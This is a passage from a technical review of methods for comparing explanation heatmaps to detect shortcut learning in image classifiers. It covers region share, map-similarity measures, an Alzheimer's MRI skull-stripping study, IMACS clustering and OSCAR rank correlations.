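| Raw | 2, 2, 6 | 2, 2, 16 |
| Divided by the total | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The raw scores differ only in the watermark. After division by the total, the background and the animal seem to lose half their importance, although their raw scores have not changed, because a larger share for one region leaves less for the others. The last row uses min-max normalisation, which subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range. This makes the two models look identical. It is also sensitive to outliers, because one pixel with a score ten times as high as any other pushes the rest of the map below about 0.1.

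Normalised maps alone can show that model B gives the watermark more importance relative to the animal, since the ratio rises from 3 to 8. They can't show whether model B relies less on the animal. To find out, the researcher needs a measure that means the same thing in both models, such as the fall in accuracy when the animal is covered. Hinns and Martens avoid much of the need for normalisation by ranking the regions within each picture.

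All the maps must come from the same test pictures. Clark and colleagues gave every model two versions of each picture, with and without the watermark, which isolates the watermark's effect on the map. Hinns and Martens trained several networks to tell horses from zebras, varying the share of zebra pictures that had the watermark. They made all the maps from a single test set in which every zebra picture had the watermark. If they had tested each network on pictures like those it was trained on, the amount of watermark in the test pictures would have changed along with the training data.

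When a region is missing from some pictures, the researcher has to decide how to average its scores. Suppose a watermark appears in 20 of 100 pictures and has a mean score of 0.5 there. What Hinns and Martens call relative aggregation averages over only those 20 pictures and gives 0.5, the watermark's importance when it is present. Their absolute aggregation also counts the other 80 pictures, as zeros, and gives 0.1, its importance in the whole collection. A rare shortcut is much easier to notice with relative aggregation.

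### Region share

If the researcher already suspects a cue, the simplest measurement is the importance of the region that contains it. Clark and colleagues divide the average importance inside the region by the average over the whole image:

$$\text{region share} = \frac{\text{mean importance in the region}}{\text{mean importance in the image}}$$

A share of 1 means the region is as important as an average part of the picture. Multiplying the share by the fraction of the picture the region covers gives the fraction of all importance that lies inside it, so a region with 5% of the pixels and a share of 2 has 10% of the importance. If that region had all the importance, its share would be 20, the highest possible. The share of a region covering half the picture can't exceed 2, so shares are hard to compare between regions of very different sizes.

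In Clark and colleagues' maps, the watermark area had a region share of about 2 on marked pictures and about 1 on the same pictures without the watermark. They found values near 2 in all three training designs, so a share of 2 alone is not strong evidence of a shortcut. The relevant evidence is how much higher the share is for the confounded model than for the balanced one.

Like any normalised score, a region's share depends on the scores elsewhere in the image. In the made-up example, the animal's share falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because the watermark's score rose. Region share also doesn't show how importance is distributed within the region or which other parts of the image matter. It works best with absolute or positive scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel and leave the total for the image, which is the denominator, close to zero.

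Hinns and Martens measure many regions at once. A segmentation model divides each photograph into labeled regions, such as "rock" and "person", and their software records the mean importance of each region. They tried this on a public collection of action photographs in which the training pictures tie each action to a setting, such as climbing to rock walls and diving to water. They trained one network on these pictures and a second on the same pictures plus some from the test set, where the settings differ. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network gave more importance to the person and generally less to the rock or water.

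One would expect this result if the added pictures weakened the shortcut. However, Hinns and Martens also cropped and flipped training pictures for the second network only. Cropping moves the person around the frame and sometimes removes part of the setting, so it could explain some of the change.

### Comparing whole maps

Region measurements can't reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for. For that, researchers compare entire maps, usually with one of four measures.

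Pearson correlation measures whether the pixels that score above average in one map also do so in the other. For maps $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying either map by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so normalisation is unnecessary. For the same reason, the correlation doesn't reflect a change in overall strength, and it is exactly 1 for the two models in the table above. A shared empty background can also raise the correlation. Suppose both maps are zero on the same half of the pixels, and the scores on the other half average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even if the two maps' scores on that other half are unrelated, the correlation over the whole image is about 0.67.

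Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the maps through small windows and averages the results. In each window, it computes

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Engineers developed SSIM for photographs, which rarely have large blank areas, but heatmaps often do. Where both maps are zero, the formula reduces to $c_1c_2/c_1c_2 = 1$, a perfect match. If 80% of the windows are blank in both maps and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.82.

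Earth mover's distance treats each map as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Moving 10% of the importance by 20 pixels takes 2 units of work. Unlike correlation, the measure reflects how far apart two maps place their importance. For example, on a strip of ten pixels, one map might put all its importance on pixel 3, a second on pixel 4 and a third on pixel 9. The first map has a correlation of −0.11 with each of the others, but its earth mover's distance is 1 to the second and 6 to the third. Like correlation, the measure can't register overall strength, because it requires maps with equal totals. Some software also calculates the distance between the lists of scores without their positions, which would be zero between any two of these three maps.

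The fourth measure is the overlap of the top-scoring areas. The researcher marks the most important pixels in each map and divides the number marked in both maps by the number marked in at least one. If each map has 100 marked pixels and 50 of them coincide, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. This measure ignores everything below the cut-off and gives no credit for marked pixels that are close together but don't coincide. The cut-off needs a precise definition, because the top 40% of pixels usually cover a much larger area than the pixels that hold 40% of the importance. Two unrelated maps will, on average, overlap more when the marked areas are larger.

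### Eight versions of the same brain scans

These measures can disagree sharply, as in Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues' *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* (2025). The same group had warned in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022) that skull-stripping creates a new, sharp edge around the brain, which a network can use as a cue.

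Tinauer and colleagues used 990 MRI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They aligned all the scans to a standard brain and prepared eight versions of each. Four versions keep the whole head, and four keep only the brain. In each set of four, one version has the normal shades of grey and the other three are binarised, so every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is either on or off. The threshold was 13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. Binarising removes the contrast between grey and white matter but preserves shape, and a higher threshold makes more of the internal anatomy visible.

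They trained the same small network, with about 300,000 weights, on each version. They ran training 30 times per design, with three sets of starting weights for each of ten random divisions of the data, and discarded runs that did not converge. All scans from one person stayed on the same side of each division. They made the heatmaps using LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

They then took the best run of the stripped grey design as a reference and compared its maps with those from the matching run of every other design. The table gives the mean accuracy over all runs and the mean similarity to the reference. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical difference between matching voxels. The last two columns give the overlap between each map and the reference, first for the areas with the top 40% of relevance and then for those with the top 10%.

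| Design | Accuracy | RMSE | Correlation | SSIM | Earth mover's distance | Top 40% overlap | Top 10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head, grey | 71.1% | 10.78 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 8.44 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Whole head, 13.75% | 62.5% | 3.85 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Whole head, 27.5% | 72.7% | 4.77 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Whole head, 41.25% | 78.0% | 6.17 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
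| Stripped, grey (reference) | 81.6% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripped, 13.75% | 78.1% | 2.79 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Stripped, 27.5% | 79.6% | 3.54 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Stripped, 41.25% | 81.6% | 3.72 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The whole-head design with the 13.75% threshold has an SSIM of 0.87 with the reference. It is the second most similar of the seven designs by SSIM or earth mover's distance, but the least similar by correlation, at 0.08. Its most important areas hardly overlap with those of the reference. It is also the least accurate design.

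Blank areas probably explain the high SSIM. Tinauer and colleagues first applied min-max normalisation, which leaves most of a map close to zero if a few voxels have very large scores. SSIM then counts the nearly blank windows as matches. The low earth mover's distance is also odd for maps whose top areas lie in different places, but it would make sense if the software compared lists of scores without their positions. Reporting only SSIM could have made these two designs appear to use nearly the same features.

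Tinauer and colleagues conclude from the accuracies and heatmaps that the networks rely mainly on the brain's volume and shape, particularly the outline that skull-stripping creates, and hardly at all on the texture of grey and white matter. The accuracies do show that shape is enough for good predictions, since a network given little more than the brain's silhouette reached 78.1%, only 3.5 points below the network given the greyscale stripped scan. The team tested such differences by comparing matching runs with McNemar's test, which considers only the scans that one model classifies correctly and the other doesn't. Of 600 comparisons of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity with the reference, 120 were significant, and only 13 of those involved the stripped binarised designs.

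Finding no significant differences is only weak evidence that the designs are equivalent, because each test set contained only about 300 scans from about 50 people. The accuracies also don't show whether the grey-scale network, which has access to texture, relies on the silhouette.

The missing evidence has to come from the heatmaps. On average, the reference model's relevance is concentrated at the boundary of the brain tissue, which supports the conclusion. The similarity figures are harder to interpret because the reference row compares each map with itself, so its perfect scores don't show how similar the maps from two runs of the same design would be. The correlation of 0.58 would mean that binarising makes practically no difference to the maps if two runs of the stripped grey design had a correlation of about 0.6, but a large difference if they had a correlation of 0.95. Tinauer and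 colleagues had up to 30 runs per design, so they could have measured the similarity between runs without further training.

Each model also received only its own version of the scans. A voxel with a value of zero contributes nothing, so LRP gives it no relevance. Skull-stripping sets everything outside the brain to zero, which confines the maps of all four stripped designs to the brain. Maps from the whole-head designs can also show relevance in the skull or neck. The stripped designs' maps would therefore resemble each other to some extent even if their networks had learned unrelated features. Calculating every measure within the brain only would reduce this effect, but it wouldn't remove differences inside the brain that come from binarising.

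The stronger evidence that skull-stripping can mislead a network comes from a second set of scans, reported in the supplement to the preprint by Tinauer and colleagues. These 759 scans came from the group's own hospital studies in Austria. The accuracy of the stripped grey design fell from 81.6% on the first set to 72.9% on the second, while the whole-head grey design stayed about the same, going from 71.1% to 72.3%. The advantage from skull-stripping therefore shrank from 10.5 percentage points to 0.6. The stripped designs with the two lower thresholds fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, compared with the 53% accuracy of calling every scan healthy.

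Tinauer and colleagues suggest that performance dropped because the number of brain voxels left after skull-stripping differed systematically between the original and the Austrian scans, which would mislead a network that relies on volume. This can't be the full explanation, because the performance of the whole-head design with the 27.5% threshold also fell, from 72.7% to 51.9%, and voxel counts for the whole-head versions were similar in the two collections. Binarised scans may transfer badly between scanners. The Austrian patients and healthy volunteers also came from two separate studies, so the groups may differ in ways other than health.

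It is debatable whether brain volume should count as a shortcut, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors use volume as a marker of the disease. The loss of accuracy on new scans supports calling volume a shortcut, at least as skull-stripping software measures it. The article appeared in *Insights into Imaging* in December 2025 with the same accuracies and similarity figures as the preprint.

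### Clustering the influential parts of images

Averages can hide that a model uses one cue for some images and another for the rest. To look for such groups, Tinauer and colleagues also clustered the heatmaps from each design. Of the three designs they discuss in detail, only the whole-head design with the 41.25% threshold had clusters that matched the diagnosis. One of its clusters showed relevance on the skull, which is not expected to help in recognising Alzheimer's disease.

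Clustering whole maps works for brain scans because alignment puts the same anatomy in the same place. In ordinary photographs, a watermark can appear anywhere, and Hinns and Martens point out that such clustering would probably split it into several groups, one for each position. Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, cluster the contents of the important regions instead. Their method, whose name stands for Image Model Attribution Comparison Summaries, compares two classifiers in five steps:

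1. For each model, choose 100 test pictures, with equal numbers of correct detections, correct rejections, false alarms and misses for the class of interest.
2. Divide every picture into a 4 × 4 grid and use a fast gradient-based method to find the five most influential of the 16 segments. This gives 500 segments per model.
3. Score these segments more carefully with Shapley values, by blurring segments one after another and recording how the prediction changes. Blurring is less likely than a grey box to introduce a new cue.
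4. Pass all the segments from both models through a third network, trained on ImageNet, and record its internal activations. Segments that look alike have similar activations.
5. Group the segments by these activations into a number of clusters that the user chooses, and compare the two models' scores within each cluster.

The third network is necessary because the two classifiers have learned different internal representations, so their activations are not directly comparable.

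Schoop and colleagues tested the method on 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flower. They trained a baseline model on the original pictures and a second model on a version in which half of the sunflower pictures had a watermark in a random place. When each model was tested on pictures like those it was trained on, the baseline model was 94.9% accurate and the second model was 91.8% accurate. When half of the test pictures in every class had the watermark, the baseline model was 95.1% accurate, but the second model's accuracy fell to 79.6%.

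When the segments were grouped into three clusters, one consisted almost entirely of pieces of watermark. Their average score for "sunflower" was close to zero in the baseline model. In the second model, it was higher than the average for any other cluster, including those with parts of sunflowers. Many of the second model's watermark segments came from images of other flowers that it had mistaken for sunflowers. The fall in accuracy had already shown that something about the watermark confused the second model, but the clusters would help a researcher who did not know about the watermark, because they show which part of the picture was responsible.

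The size of the difference between the two averages is less reliable, because each average comes from different pictures. The method deliberately samples each model's mistakes, and the second model's mistakes include many watermarked flowers, so its sample is likely to contain more watermarks and more cases where the watermark changed the answer. Scoring every segment with both models would separate this effect from a real difference in importance.

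As a check, Schoop and colleagues compared the baseline model with an untrained network. The untrained network's scores were close to zero in every cluster, although the clusters still grouped similar-looking segments. A third network does the grouping, so a cluster of similar-looking segments is not evidence that either model uses what those segments have in common.

They also compared a model trained on real overhead images of Europe with one trained on real overhead images of the United States. The European model was 93.3% accurate on its own test images but only 38.7% accurate on the American ones. In one cluster, it gave high scores for "residential" to patches of greenery, nearly all from images it had wrongly labelled as residential. The American model gave high scores to roofs, streets and small buildings beside greenery. The comparison shows what kind of mistake the European model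 makes, but not which property of its training images caused it, because the two collections differ in much more than their vegetation.

Cutting pictures into segments discards information about position. If all of a model's influential segments came from the same corner, as with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, the clusters would not show it. Schoop and colleagues suggest adding a summary of where the most important segments lie.

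## Comparing region rankings across three models

Comparing two models' heatmaps can show where the models differ, but not whether the difference involves a suspected cue. Anyone can see a watermark, but clinicians generally can't tell a patient's sex reliably from a brain scan. Neural networks can. If the heatmap of an Alzheimer's classifier highlights a patch of brain tissue, nobody can judge by eye whether that patch reveals the patient's sex.

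*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) adds a third model, which predicts the suspected attribute. If that attribute is sex, for example, the third model's heatmaps show which regions a network uses to recognise sex. If the suspect classifier's ranking of regions resembles the sex model's ranking more than its own task explains, the classifier may be using sex as a shortcut. The method is called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations).

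### From heatmaps to rankings

OSCAR has six steps:

1. Train three models. The baseline model learns the task, such as recognising Alzheimer's disease, from data that balance the attribute across the labels. The test model, which is the one under suspicion, learns the same task from data that may be confounded. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute from the baseline's training images.
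2. Make heatmaps of the same held-out images with all three models.
3. Divide every image into the same regions. These can be squares of a grid, areas of an anatomical atlas, or superpixels, which are irregular patches that follow edges in the images.
4. Average the importance within each region, then rank the regions of each image from most important (rank 1) to least important.
5. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all the images. A region with ranks 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9 in five images gets a 2. The list of medians is the model's rank profile.
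6. Correlate the three rank profiles, and map how much each region contributes to the result.

Ranking regions makes normalisation unnecessary but discards how much they differ in importance, because the top region has rank 1 whether it holds 60% of the importance or 5%. Ranking the regions separately for each image keeps a few images with extreme scores from dominating the profile. Achara and colleagues got less informative results when they averaged the scores over all images before ranking the regions.

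Each heatmap explains the class its own model predicts, so when the baseline and test models predict different classes for an image, their heatmaps are not directly comparable.

### Three correlations

The simplest comparison is the ordinary correlation between the test model's profile and the attribute model's, which Achara and colleagues call the pairwise correlation. It can be high for uninteresting reasons, such as every model ranking the centre of the picture above the corners.

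Their main statistic is the partial correlation between the test model's ranks and the attribute model's ranks, controlling for the baseline's. To compute it, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline's and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. The researcher does the same for the attribute model, then correlates the two sets of residuals. The deviation-based correlation is between the test model's residuals and the attribute model's original ranks. It measures whether the test model departs from the baseline in the direction of the attribute model.

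Both can be calculated from three ordinary correlations. With $T$ for the test model, $A$ for the attribute model and $B$ for the baseline,

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{dev}} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{TB}^2}}$$

Suppose the test and attribute models' profiles correlate at 0.8, and the baseline's profile correlates at 0.6 with the test model's and 0.5 with the attribute model's. Their shared resemblance to the baseline accounts for a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which leaves 0.5. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.75}$ gives a partial correlation of about 0.72, and dividing by $\sqrt{0.64}$ gives a deviation-based correlation of 0.625. If the test and attribute profiles had correlated at only 0.3, both statistics would be zero, because the baseline would explain the whole resemblance.

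An earlier version of the method subtracted ranks instead of fitting a line. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) subtracted the baseline's ranks from those of each of the other two models and correlated the two sets of differences. Using ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, they found correlations of 0.85 and 0.59 in two experiments on sex and 0.32 in one on race. Both sets of differences contain the baseline's ranks, so they would correlate at about 0.5 even if the three rankings were unrelated and equally spread out. After Achara and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test, only the 0.85 remained significant. Fitting a line avoids this problem because the residuals of unrelated profiles are also unrelated on average.

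To show where the alignment comes from, OSCAR breaks the partial correlation down by region. It standardises both sets of residuals to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies them region by region. Summing the products and dividing by the number of regions minus one gives the partial correlation. Residuals of 1.5 and 1.2 give a product of 1.8, but so do residuals of −1.5 and −1.2. A bright region on the resulting map may therefore be one that both models use more than the baseline predicts, or one that both use less. Showing the signs of the residuals next to the map would distinguish these cases.

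### Faces, chest X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on three public data sets, with sex as the suspected attribute in each. The tasks were to recognise blond hair in the CelebA celebrity portraits, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the CheXpert chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in the ADNI brain scans. The table gives the number of training images in each group.

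| Data set and label | Training set | Women without label | Men without label | Women with label | Men with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,374 |
| CelebA, blond hair | Confounded | 25 | 4,975 | 4,975 | 25 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Balanced | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Confounded | 25 | 4,975 | 4,975 | 25 |
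| ADNI, Alzheimer's disease | Balanced | 433 | 449 | 182 | 225 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's disease | Confounded | 859 | 21 | 8 | 459 |

In the confounded face and X-ray sets, a rule based only on sex would classify 99.5% of the images correctly, compared with 80% for a rule based only on the watermark in Clark and colleagues' confounded design. The eight scans of women with Alzheimer's disease came from only two people. A method for detecting shortcuts ought to succeed in such extreme cases.

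The problem is visible from accuracy alone. Achara and colleagues tested each model on images balanced by sex and recorded its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and label. The confounded ResNet50 models scored 21% on faces and 26% on X-rays. The confounded models using InceptionV3, another standard network, scored 17% and 35%. Guessing would give 50%, so something linked to sex was leading these models towards the wrong answer.

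The partial correlations were also high. The next table gives their range across the different ways of dividing the images into regions, along with the AUC of a simple classifier that predicts sex from the activations in each model's second-to-last layer. The AUC is the probability that this classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

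| Data set and network | Partial correlation | AUC for sex, confounded model | AUC for sex, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI, ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

In most rows, the balanced model encodes sex about as well as the confounded one (InceptionV3 on X-rays is an exception, with a gap of 0.12), although its worst-group accuracy is much higher. Being able to read sex from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses sex for its task. Achara and colleagues also removed from the activations the single direction that best predicted sex. This did not noticeably change the predictions of either the confounded or the balanced models. They conclude that the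 confounded models' reliance on sex does not depend on any single direction.

A useful test must also give low values when there is little shortcut to find. To check this, Achara and colleagues added discordant images, such as portraits of blond men, which break the link between sex and label. They raised the number in each of the two rare groups from 25 to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, bringing discordant images to as much as 40% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero on X-rays and from strongly positive to negative on faces. A negative value would mean that the test model ranked regions in the opposite order to the gender model after controlling for the baseline.

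Achara and colleagues attribute this contrast to where the shortcut appears in the image. Signs of gender occupy particular parts of a face, so when a model stops using them, importance can shift consistently to other parts. Signs of sex in a chest X-ray, such as the shadow of breast tissue, cover much of the image and leave no clear alternative. The region maps fit this explanation. On faces, the lower part contributed most at first, and the hair became more prominent as discordant images were added. On X-rays, the contributions were spread widely.

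The other two correlations were less useful. On X-rays, both the pairwise and the deviation-based correlation hardly changed as the training set became more balanced. Achara and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues are harder for the deviation-based correlation to detect, but the formulas allow a simpler explanation. The deviation-based correlation equals the partial correlation times $\sqrt{1-r_{AB}^2}$, and this factor stays the same if the baseline and attribute models do. The deviation-based correlation can stay nearly flat while the partial correlation falls only if the factor is small, which means that the effusion and sex models rank regions very similarly. For example, if $r_{AB}$ is 0.95, the factor is 0.31. The partial correlation is then sensitive to small errors in the profiles, because the baseline explains most of the attribute model's ranks and leaves little to correlate.

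To check stability, Achara and colleagues trained each model on faces 100 times, using a different random seed each time. The pairwise and partial correlations varied little between seeds, and the deviation-based correlation varied somewhat more. Every other result, including the series with added discordant images, comes from a single seed. The score for a very strong shortcut was stable, but intermediate scores, where a researcher would most need the method, may be less stable.

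Most of these results used Grad-CAM. With LRP, VGG16's scores were more stable and MobileNetV3-Large's were less stable, which is a reason to try more than one attribution method before relying on any one of them. Achara and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, using a version of LRP designed for transformers. As the number of discordant images increased, the transformer's partial correlations followed a similar pattern.

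### Turning down the suspected regions

If the region maps identify where a shortcut lies, reducing the influence of those regions should improve the model's answers. Achara and colleagues tested this without retraining. They multiplied the features at each position in the network's last grid by a weight, just before the network averaged the grid over the whole image. The weight was lower where the test model aligned with the attribute model and higher where it aligned with the baseline. They chose the strength of both adjustments on three quarters of the test images, measured the result on the remaining quarter, and repeated this so that each quarter was used once for measurement.

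The control is the average result of ten maps, each made by moving the original map's values to distant positions at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data set and network | Unchanged model | With the region map | With displaced maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
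| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The gain of 54 percentage points for ResNet50 on faces is the best evidence that OSCAR had found regions that mattered, because changing their weights changed the model's answers. Balanced accuracy, which counts both labels equally, also rose from 68.5% to 85.1%. The adjustment strengthens the hair and weakens the face, so the gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. On X-rays, the effect was small or slightly negative. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because effusions don't appear in one fixed place. The adjustment is more useful for testing the maps than for fixing the model, since anyone who can compute the maps has already trained a balanced model.

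### Alignment and the baseline

A median rank for each position is meaningful only if the position contains the same thing in every image. A watermark that appeared in different places across images would barely affect any median. Cropped faces and frontal chest X-rays line up roughly, and Achara and colleagues used image registration to match their brain heatmaps to an atlas. They leave the method's sensitivity to misalignment for future work.

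The baseline may itself use the shortcut. Achara and colleagues accept this and call the baseline an approximate reference. Their balanced face set used all the blond men available for training, but men still made up only 35% of the blond group and half of the other group. Gender therefore remained slightly predictive of hair color. If the baseline also relies on gender, the partial correlation removes that shared reliance and understates how much the test model uses the shortcut.

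Chance variation in the baseline causes a different error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Their correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were too noisy to remove the full effect of temperature.

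A baseline's rank profile is similarly a noisy measurement of what balanced training produces. Suppose the test model is simply a second run of the balanced design, so there is no extra shortcut to find. If the two runs' profiles have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the attribute model's, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.36)}} = 0.25$$

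when it ought to be zero. If the correlations with the attribute model were −0.6, the result would be −0.25. This may explain part of the reversal on faces. A hair-colour model favours the hair and a gender model favours the face, so their profiles could well be negatively correlated, and noise alone would then make the partial correlation of a nearly balanced model negative. Averaging the profiles of five independently trained baselines would reduce the error in this example from 0.25 to about 0.08.

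### Neighbouring regions are not independent

Achara and colleagues test significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffled profile correlates as strongly as the real one. This treats the regions as exchangeable, meaning that any region could equally well have had any other region's rank. But neighbouring regions in a smooth heatmap have similar ranks, and shuffling destroys that pattern. Two unrelated smooth maps can therefore resemble each other by chance much more often than two shuffled ones.

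On faces and X-rays, ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps are very smooth because they are enlarged from only 7 × 7 = 49 values. Dividing a map into 256 superpixels therefore gives at most 49 independent measurements. With 49 independent regions, a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.28 to count as significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about ±0.12 for 256.

NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a 2026 benchmark from a software toolbox for comparing brain maps, measured this error using pairs of simulated maps that are smooth but unrelated. At realistic levels of smoothness, shuffling the regions produced false positives in 60–70% of cases instead of 5%. The maps had only about 10 effective degrees of freedom whether the brain was divided into 70 regions or 400, which would raise the threshold to nearly ±0.6. Grad-CAM maps may be more or less smooth than brain maps, so these figures show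 that the error can be serious but don't estimate its size for OSCAR.

One solution is to replace the shuffled profiles with random maps that are as smooth as the original. In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) break a map into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and randomly rotate patterns of similar fineness among themselves. In their simulations, this kept the false positive rate between 2.1% and 5.6% at every level of smoothness, while two established alternatives reached 12.3% and 36.3% on the smoothest maps.

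A more direct option is to train additional balanced models with new seeds and use each in turn as the test model. Their partial correlations show the values OSCAR produces when there is no added shortcut, and these values already include the effects of smooth maps and a noisy baseline. The 100 balanced face models from the stability check could have been used for this comparison.

The partial correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 for the confounded models exceed all of these thresholds. The intermediate values in the series with added discordant images are less secure. Achara and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals by resampling the test images, but these intervals cover only variation between test images and leave out variation between training runs.

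### The same place for different reasons

Even a reliable correlation between rankings shows only that two models rely on similar regions. Suppose a hair-colour model relies partly on eyebrow colour, a reasonable clue, while the gender model relies on eyebrow thickness. If the baseline uses only the hair on the head, the partial correlation will rise even though the hair-colour model does not use gender.

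The brain scans present the same difficulty. The sex model's heatmaps included medial temporal regions, which are among the first to shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so a classifier could use them to detect the disease. The baseline's profile accounts for this overlap only to the extent that the baseline relies on those regions as the test model does. The sex model also classified only 79.3% of the test scans correctly, so its heatmaps don't fully show where signs of sex appear.

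OSCAR can also miss a shortcut that overlaps the legitimate evidence. Effusions usually collect at the bottom of the lungs, where the shadow of breast tissue may fall. A confounded model could switch from using the fluid to using the shadow without changing its ranking of regions much, and OSCAR would then measure little alignment beyond the baseline. A low partial correlation therefore can't rule out this kind of shortcut, though a drop in worst-group accuracy could still reveal it.

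## How much heatmaps differ by chance

Training the same design twice produces two different networks. The random seed sets the starting weights, the order of the pictures and often which units are switched off during training (dropout). Two networks that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate and still have different heatmaps. A difference in heatmaps between two training designs therefore counts as evidence only if it is larger than the differences between networks of the same design.

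### Why equally accurate models differ

A photograph of a car usually shows headlights, wheels and windows, and any one of these is enough to identify the car. Once a network can recognise wheels, it classifies most of the training cars correctly. Few errors remain to drive further learning, so it may never learn to recognise headlights.

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a simplified case with two features per class. Both features appear in 80% of the pictures, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. A network quickly learns one feature, which is enough to classify 90% of the training pictures correctly, and memorises the rest from incidental noise. It then scores 100% on the training pictures and 90% on new ones, whichever feature it learned. The random starting weights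 determine which feature it learns, and each is equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this result for a two-layer convolutional network.

Two networks of this kind would learn different features for a given class half the time, and their heatmaps would then highlight different parts of the same car. Allen-Zhu and Li show heatmaps like this from ten ResNet-34 networks that differ only in random seed. The networks' accuracy also fits the theory. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, single ResNet-34 networks averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Averaging the outputs of ten networks raised accuracy to 76.9%. If all ten had learned the same features, they would have made mostly the same mistakes, and averaging would have helped much less.

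Retraining some simpler models with the same data and settings changes nothing. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, for example, has a single best solution in that case, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on data like the training data, so that training pushes every model towards it. When a procedure is underspecified, the seed alone can determine which shortcut a model learns. Chance variation can therefore differ between designs. If a watermark predicts the label better than anything else in the picture, models trained from most seeds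 will probably learn to use it, while the seed may matter more in a balanced design.

In an early study, *Agree to Disagree* (2021), Watson and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy, then trained another classifier to tell which of two networks a heatmap came from. The classifier was right about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Watson and colleagues converted this accuracy into an "explanation consistency" of about 33%, but that is not the proportion of important pixels that the maps share. A classifier can succeed by detecting a small but regular difference, so its accuracy shows that the maps differed systematically but not by how much.

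### Varying one source of randomness at a time

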